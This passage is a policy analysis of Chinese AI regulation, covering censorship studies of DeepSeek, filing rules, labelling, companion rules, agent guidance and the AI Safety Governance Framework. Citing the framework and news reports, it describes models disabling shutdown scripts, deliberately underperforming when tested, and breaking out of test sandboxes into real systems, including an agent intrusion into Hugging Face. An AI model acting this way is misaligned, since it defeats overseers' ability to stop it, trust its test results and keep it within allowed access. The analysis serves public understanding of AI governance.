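The broadest comparison is *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, by the political scientists Pan and Xu (2026). They put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five based on American ones, and repeated this 100 times. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked, and events that the authorities had censored on social media. DeepSeek refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies were shorter and less accurate.

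Those refusal rates don't show that DeepSeek would miss TC260's 5% limit. Pan and Xu deliberately chose sensitive subjects, and a Chinese company might put many of their questions in its bank of questions the model should refuse. The models are also old by December 2026 standards, and the newest American one is GPT-4o.

TC260's limits on refusals would encourage models to answer fluently along approved lines instead of refusing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, looked for this behaviour in three DeepSeek models. Its evaluation, published in September 2025, found that they repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models used for comparison. Because CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China over AI, it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the test.

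When a hosted chatbot refuses a question, software may have blocked the question before it reached the model, the model may have declined to answer, or a second filter may have deleted the reply. To find out which happened, researchers need to test the model outside the company's website. They can run an open-weight model on their own computers without the company's filters. If it still refuses, the refusal comes from the model's training, provided that nobody has added new instructions or filters. Guangdong's officials can make much the same comparison with their two sets of test accounts.

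In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of built-in censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model. They collected politically sensitive prompts that R1 refused and other models answered, then varied the wording, context and language. They concluded that the censorship probably came from choices made during training. Because they selected prompts that R1 refused, their results can't show how often an ordinary user would encounter the censorship.

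None of this proves that the CAC's rules caused the refusals. Chinese companies censored online content long before 2023 and might have trained their chatbots to be careful even without a filing system. A model can also lack information because censors have been deleting material from the Chinese internet for decades. Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models remained more restrictive in English, where the training data should be more varied, so they suspect deliberate adjustment more than missing data. But a company could make that adjustment out of habit or fear of the police, rather than because of the CAC's rules.

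Comparing one company's model before and after filing, or its Chinese and overseas versions, would provide better evidence. For now, the TC260 documents show that companies have a strong reason to train models this way, and the studies show models behaving as one would then expect. The rules very likely affect what models say, but nobody has measured how much.

### Why open-weight models are an awkward case

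The Interim Measures cover only services for the mainland public and don't mention publishing a model's weights. DeepSeek's own chatbot is clearly a public service, but releasing weights for others to download is harder to classify. The safest reading is that whoever uses the weights to offer a service to people in China has to file.

The CAC can still influence which models those companies choose. TC260's 2024 requirements allowed a service to use another company's base model only if that model had already been filed, which favoured Chinese models over foreign ones such as Llama. The 2025 standard drops this clause, but the compliance guide still treats building on an unfiled foreign open-weight model as a mistake. The preference for Chinese models therefore seems to persist.

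The 2025 standard also covers models that run on a user's device. Companies must put a keyword filter on the device, keep safety logs and send updates when the device goes online. Three of the services that completed filing in September and October 2026 run on phones.

The CAC's rules don't bind someone abroad who downloads DeepSeek's weights, but the model still behaves as the company trained it to. Chinese content rules can therefore affect answers in countries where the CAC has no authority. Users can retrain the model to undo this effect, and Naseh and colleagues proposed ways to remove R1's censorship, but most people who use an app built on the model will never do that.

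### Does approval hold the industry back?

Critics complain that approval burdens companies and that it suppresses speech. The first complaint has support from inside China. Lawyers told Bit Wise that procedures were poorly defined and kept changing, and one said the CAC was struggling to keep up with applications. Bit Wise expected some companies to turn to business customers or launch abroad first. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which only about 45% had completed filing. But 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions that may never have wanted to launch them.

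In August 2024 Zhuang promised to "optimize the filing process for large models" and lower companies' compliance costs. Some local governments also pay companies that complete the process. One Beijing development zone gives a company 1 million yuan (about $140,000) for completing a filing, and Shanghai's Xuhui district offers up to 5 million yuan in total for filings and registrations.

The number of filings is fairly good evidence that the approval process hasn't stifled the industry, but weaker evidence that it places little burden on companies, because nobody knows how many services they abandoned, delayed or never proposed. Subsidies also encourage companies to file products they might otherwise not have bothered with.

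An industry can do very well while its products avoid the same subjects, so pointing to growth doesn't address the complaint about speech. Officials and their supporters mostly reply, as Zhuang does, that control and growth go together. Zheng Ning, a law professor at the Communication University of China, told China Daily that using the technology and governing it are "two sides of the same coin".

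In the same article Shen Juncheng, an employee of the AI company MiniMax, praised a policy environment that "encourages technological advancement". MiniMax helped to draft the 2025 standard, as did Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the list of drafters includes a Shen Juncheng. Large companies can evidently accept rules that they help to write, but their approval is less informative about smaller competitors. A company that needs the CAC's permission to launch also has little to gain from criticising the agency in a state newspaper.

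## How has the agency responded to AI companions, agents and loss of control?

Since 2025 the CAC has written binding rules for AI harms that people already encounter, such as unlabelled fakes and chatbots that encourage emotional dependence. It has relied mostly on guidance for agents and loss of control, and ignoring guidance is not an offence in itself.

| Measure | Date | Does it bind companies? |
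|---|---|---|
| Labelling measures | In force 1 September 2025 | Yes |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | In force 1 January 2026 | It is law, but it sets tasks for the state |
| Companion rules | In force 15 July 2026 | Yes |
| Guidance on agents | Issued May 2026 | Not by itself |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Issued 14 September 2026 | No |

### Labels, and a clause in the law

The deep synthesis rules already required labels but did not specify what they should look like. In March 2025 the CAC and three other bodies issued measures that did, along with a mandatory national standard on the format.

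A company that generates content with AI must label it twice. People must be able to see or hear the first label, which is a line of text on a picture, a notice at the start of a video, or, in audio, either a spoken notice or the Morse code for "AI" (short-long, short-short). The second label is stored in the file's metadata. It records that AI made the content, identifies the company that provided it, and includes a reference number.

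Platforms then have to check what users upload. If the metadata contains an AI label, the platform marks the post as AI-generated. If there is no label but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform marks it as possibly AI-generated. If there is no label or declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it marks the post as suspected AI-generated content. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and app stores must ask developers whether their apps generate AI content.

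A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must first explain the user's responsibilities and keep a record for at least six months. The hidden label is easy to lose because a screenshot doesn't keep the original file's metadata. Without the labels, the system depends on users' honesty and on how well platforms can detect AI content.

Separate rules, in force since June 2025, forbid businesses from making facial recognition the only way to verify someone's identity when another method would serve the same purpose.

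China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, and to improving ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it places no new duties on AI companies. Because a law outranks anything the CAC can issue alone, the article probably gives later rules a stronger legal basis.

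### Companions

The CAC sought comment on draft rules for "human-like" AI from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026) describes them as a move to rein in fast-growing businesses such as AI companionship and virtual idols. The CAC issued the final text on 10 April with the state planning agency, the industry and police ministries and the market regulator, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

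The final rules are narrower than the draft, which covered products that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. Mayer Brown's *China Issues Draft Rules on Interactive AI Services* (2026) took that to include personalised assistants and interactive chatbots as well as companions. The final rules cover only "continuous" emotional interaction. Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026) explains that they exclude customer service bots, work assistants and study tools unless these offer such interaction.

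Companies may not aim to replace users' social lives, control their minds or make them addicted. They also may not flatter users so much that it damages their real relationships. When a user shows signs of over-reliance, the service must display a pop-up reminder that they are talking to an AI. The draft had also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

The rules for minors changed more. Under the draft, a company could offer emotional companionship to a minor if a guardian agreed. Zhang and Cai (2026) report in *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* that the final text bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for all minors, even with a guardian's consent. Other human-like services need that consent only for children under 14, so a 15-year-old can talk to an AI confidant without it.

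The draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly spoke of suicide or self-harm, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. As Siyue (2026) describes it in *明日起正式生效！你的“AI好友”，多了一层安全屏障*, the final version requires the company to detect extreme emotions, offer supportive guidance and carry out an "emergency intervention". This leaves more to the company's judgement than the draft did.

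Older requirements also apply. A service with a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users has to send a security assessment to the provincial CAC office, and the rules provide for algorithm filing. The list of forbidden content starts with the familiar category of subversion, separatism and harm to national security (Economic Information Daily, 2026), followed by self-harm.

### Companies pulled back before anyone fined them

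Tencent removed the tool for building custom characters from its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would close the similar tools in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Song and Wen (2026), in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*, asked Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, why the companies were removing the tools. He pointed to the cost of compliance and to uncertainty about what counts as "emotional" interaction, since people understand the word differently.

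The rules had a large effect before anyone had enforced them, and probably led to the removal of some harmless characters along with the risky ones. Xue expected little damage to AI agents in general, because companionship is only one of their many uses. He was less sure that the rules would protect people who still use companions, because the conversations are private and one-to-one.

One manufacturer of companion robots announced more than 13,000 orders at the launch of a full-size model in late June, before the rules took effect. Zhang Li, a law professor in Chongqing, told Legal Daily (2026) that such products still need more detailed standards, clearer rules on liability and actual enforcement. He also argued that a company shouldn't be able to reduce its responsibility by blaming the machine's "autonomous behaviour".

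In other areas, the CAC enforces its AI rules largely through its Qinglang ("clear and bright") campaigns, in which officials spend a few months on one kind of problem. One campaign, from November 2024 to February 2025, dealt with problems with recommendation algorithms, including filter bubbles, rigged trending lists and the treatment of delivery workers. Another, on the misuse of AI, began in April 2025. By June the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 items of content and penalised some 3,700 accounts.

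Those are the agency's own totals, and they don't separate fraudulent deepfakes from missing labels. They are also small compared with its ordinary work. Zhuang has reported that 828 million illegal or harmful items were removed between 2021 and 2025 across all online content, not only AI.

### Guidance on agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the planning agency and the industry ministry jointly issued guidance on AI agents. The outlet AI Spectrum India links the guidance to worries about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became a craze in China. A national database recorded 111 security vulnerabilities related to OpenClaw in the second half of April, and government agencies warned of fake add-ons that carried malware.

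The guidance calls for developers to get better at noticing when an agent misbehaves, stepping in, blocking it and recovering afterwards. It lists "operational loss of control" as a security risk alongside data poisoning and software flaws, and calls for users to keep the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The article, a Reuters report, describes these as requirements, but "expectations" might be more accurate because guidance of this kind normally sets out what the government wants from officials and companies without creating penalties.

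The binding rules still apply to agents. An agent offered as a public generative AI service must file, and one that acts as a companion must also follow the July rules.

### Three versions of a safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework covers the most severe risks in the greatest detail. TC260, the standards committee, writes it under CAC guidance and has published a new version every September since 2024. Each version lists risks and pairs them with technical and administrative remedies.

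TC260 presented the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China's foreign ministry had issued in October 2023. In the passages that MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes, the ministry encouraged using AI to prevent AI risks and supported United Nations discussions about an international body to govern AI. The initiative is a diplomatic statement and puts no duties on companies. The CAC's announcement of version 3.0, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), still names the initiative as the basis for the first two versions. The preface to version 3.0 refers instead to four "questions of the times" about AI, a phrase that also appeared in state coverage of Xi's speech in July.

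**Loss of control.** In its 2024 framework, TC260 wrote that it could not rule out a future AI that obtains outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humans for control. The 2025 version added that such a system might emerge after a sudden leap in intelligence. It also introduced the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control" and proposed circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations.

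TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports that some models disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, and that others deliberately performed worse when they detected that they were being tested. It also mentions models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. It names no company, but the last case resembles the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a system and to trust the results of safety tests.

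In the preface, TC260 goes further and writes that AI has begun to show a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速), in which models optimise themselves and each improvement helps to produce the next. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether this will outrun people's ability to foresee and control it. This is a considerable shift for a document prepared under a regulator that began by treating chatbots as a source of content.

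The first version of the framework already covered the risk that AI could help people with bad intentions obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, as the newsletter Geopolitechs notes in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The second version described how terrorists could do this by using a model's ability to look things up. Its guidance for developers was to keep such sensitive material out of training data. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) call this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed admission that training a modern model involves knowledge with both peaceful and military uses.

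Sheehan and Singer also found that version 2.0 contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models. TC260 warned that flaws in a base model spread to everything built on it and that criminals could train "malicious models" more easily, but it proposed little more than stronger assessment. In the 2026 text, TC260 raises the harder problem that users can remove an open model's safeguards and the developer has no way to fix every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit them. In a CCTV interview that 华侨网 reposted as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the presenter said version 3.0 draws "red lines" for downloading and using open models. Because the document is voluntary, crossing those lines carries no penalty in itself.

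In 2026, TC260 gave agents their own risk category and a risk management framework that fills 14 pages of the English text. It worries about poisoned tools, corrupted memories, and agents that misread their instructions or have more access than they need. It also describes an agent that decides on its own to attack a computer system while pursuing a legitimate goal.

The same version promotes "sandbox" supervision, in which companies test new technology under official oversight with some room for mistakes. This is different from the technical sandbox that a misbehaving agent escapes from. The companion rules also call for a sandbox platform. TC260 makes innovation the "first priority" in its principles but also asks for prompt action on risks to public rights, national security and human survival.

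The list includes some items that are not safety problems in the usual sense. TC260 counts "illegal information" among the harmful outputs a model might produce, and foreign export controls among the risks to the supply chain.

### How seriously to take it

Sheehan and Singer, both at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, see growing official concern about severe risks and think TC260's framework is mainly for a Chinese audience. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's own cybersecurity week rather than at the UN meetings a week later. Within four months of the first version, it had also released a draft plan for technical standards, and some of those on labelling are now in force. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading AI risks.

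Thorbecke (2026), by contrast, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, takes version 3.0's English text as a sign that it was "clearly aimed" at Western readers. This is weak evidence, because the two earlier versions also had official English translations. The record of turning guidance into standards seems to be better evidence of the framework's purpose.

The rules companies must follow give reason not to read much into the agency's attention to loss of control. Sheehan and Singer themselves write that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules and that this is unlikely to change. The filing tests support their view, since they set pass marks for subversion and discrimination but none for deception or self-copying. Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, conceded in CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that regular professional testing of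 models' safety guardrails was still missing and urgently needed.

In November 2025 CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, gave loss of control "medium-low" priority because it judged that the harm would be very severe but was unlikely to happen soon. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Beijing-based Concordia AI, reported this rating and CAICT's remark that Chinese tests concentrate on compliance with domestic laws and values. The same month, experts at the CAC's World Internet Conference proposed international emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment, but the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

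However, that evidence predates Xi's call for AI to remain under human control, and it predates Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, getting around a testing sandbox. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) still finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Version 3.0 reads as if its drafters both hold that view and worry about losing control of AI.

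Sheehan and Singer are probably right that the concern is real, since a diplomatic gesture would not need details such as shutdown scripts and faked test results. But companies do not yet have to address it before launching a product. Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told CCTV that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when they supervise companies (*Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, China Daily, 2026). If they do, companies will have a reason to follow it even without a legal duty.

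The Interim Measures apply when a company offers a service to the public, but the escapes that TC260 describes happened during testing. A laboratory could therefore lose control of a model that it never had to file, and no benchmark for products would close that gap.

### Would a general AI law change this?

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a law that would cover AI systems from design and training to retirement. He argues that the current mix of broad principles and low-level regulations is poorly coordinated and leaves it unclear who is in charge. As a later step, he wants a "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily halt the development or use of a specific high-risk technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He cites warnings from AI scientists that a misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival.

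The companion rules, like the Interim Measures, are ministry-level regulations, which on their own can create only modest penalties. Pausing a laboratory's research is a much bigger step, and Zhou wants the legislature to authorise it explicitly.

Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers don't agree on whether the country needs such a law now. Under the existing approach, which Xue calls "slicing," regulators take one use of AI at a time and write rules for its particular dangers. This lets them move quickly, as they did with companions, but it is harder to apply to a risk that isn't tied to any one product.

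The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023. The legislature's later plans were vaguer, and AI Safety in China judged at the end of 2025 that the legislature was not treating the law as urgent. Meanwhile, two groups of scholars, one led by Zhou, have written model laws. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation, The Straits Times reported.
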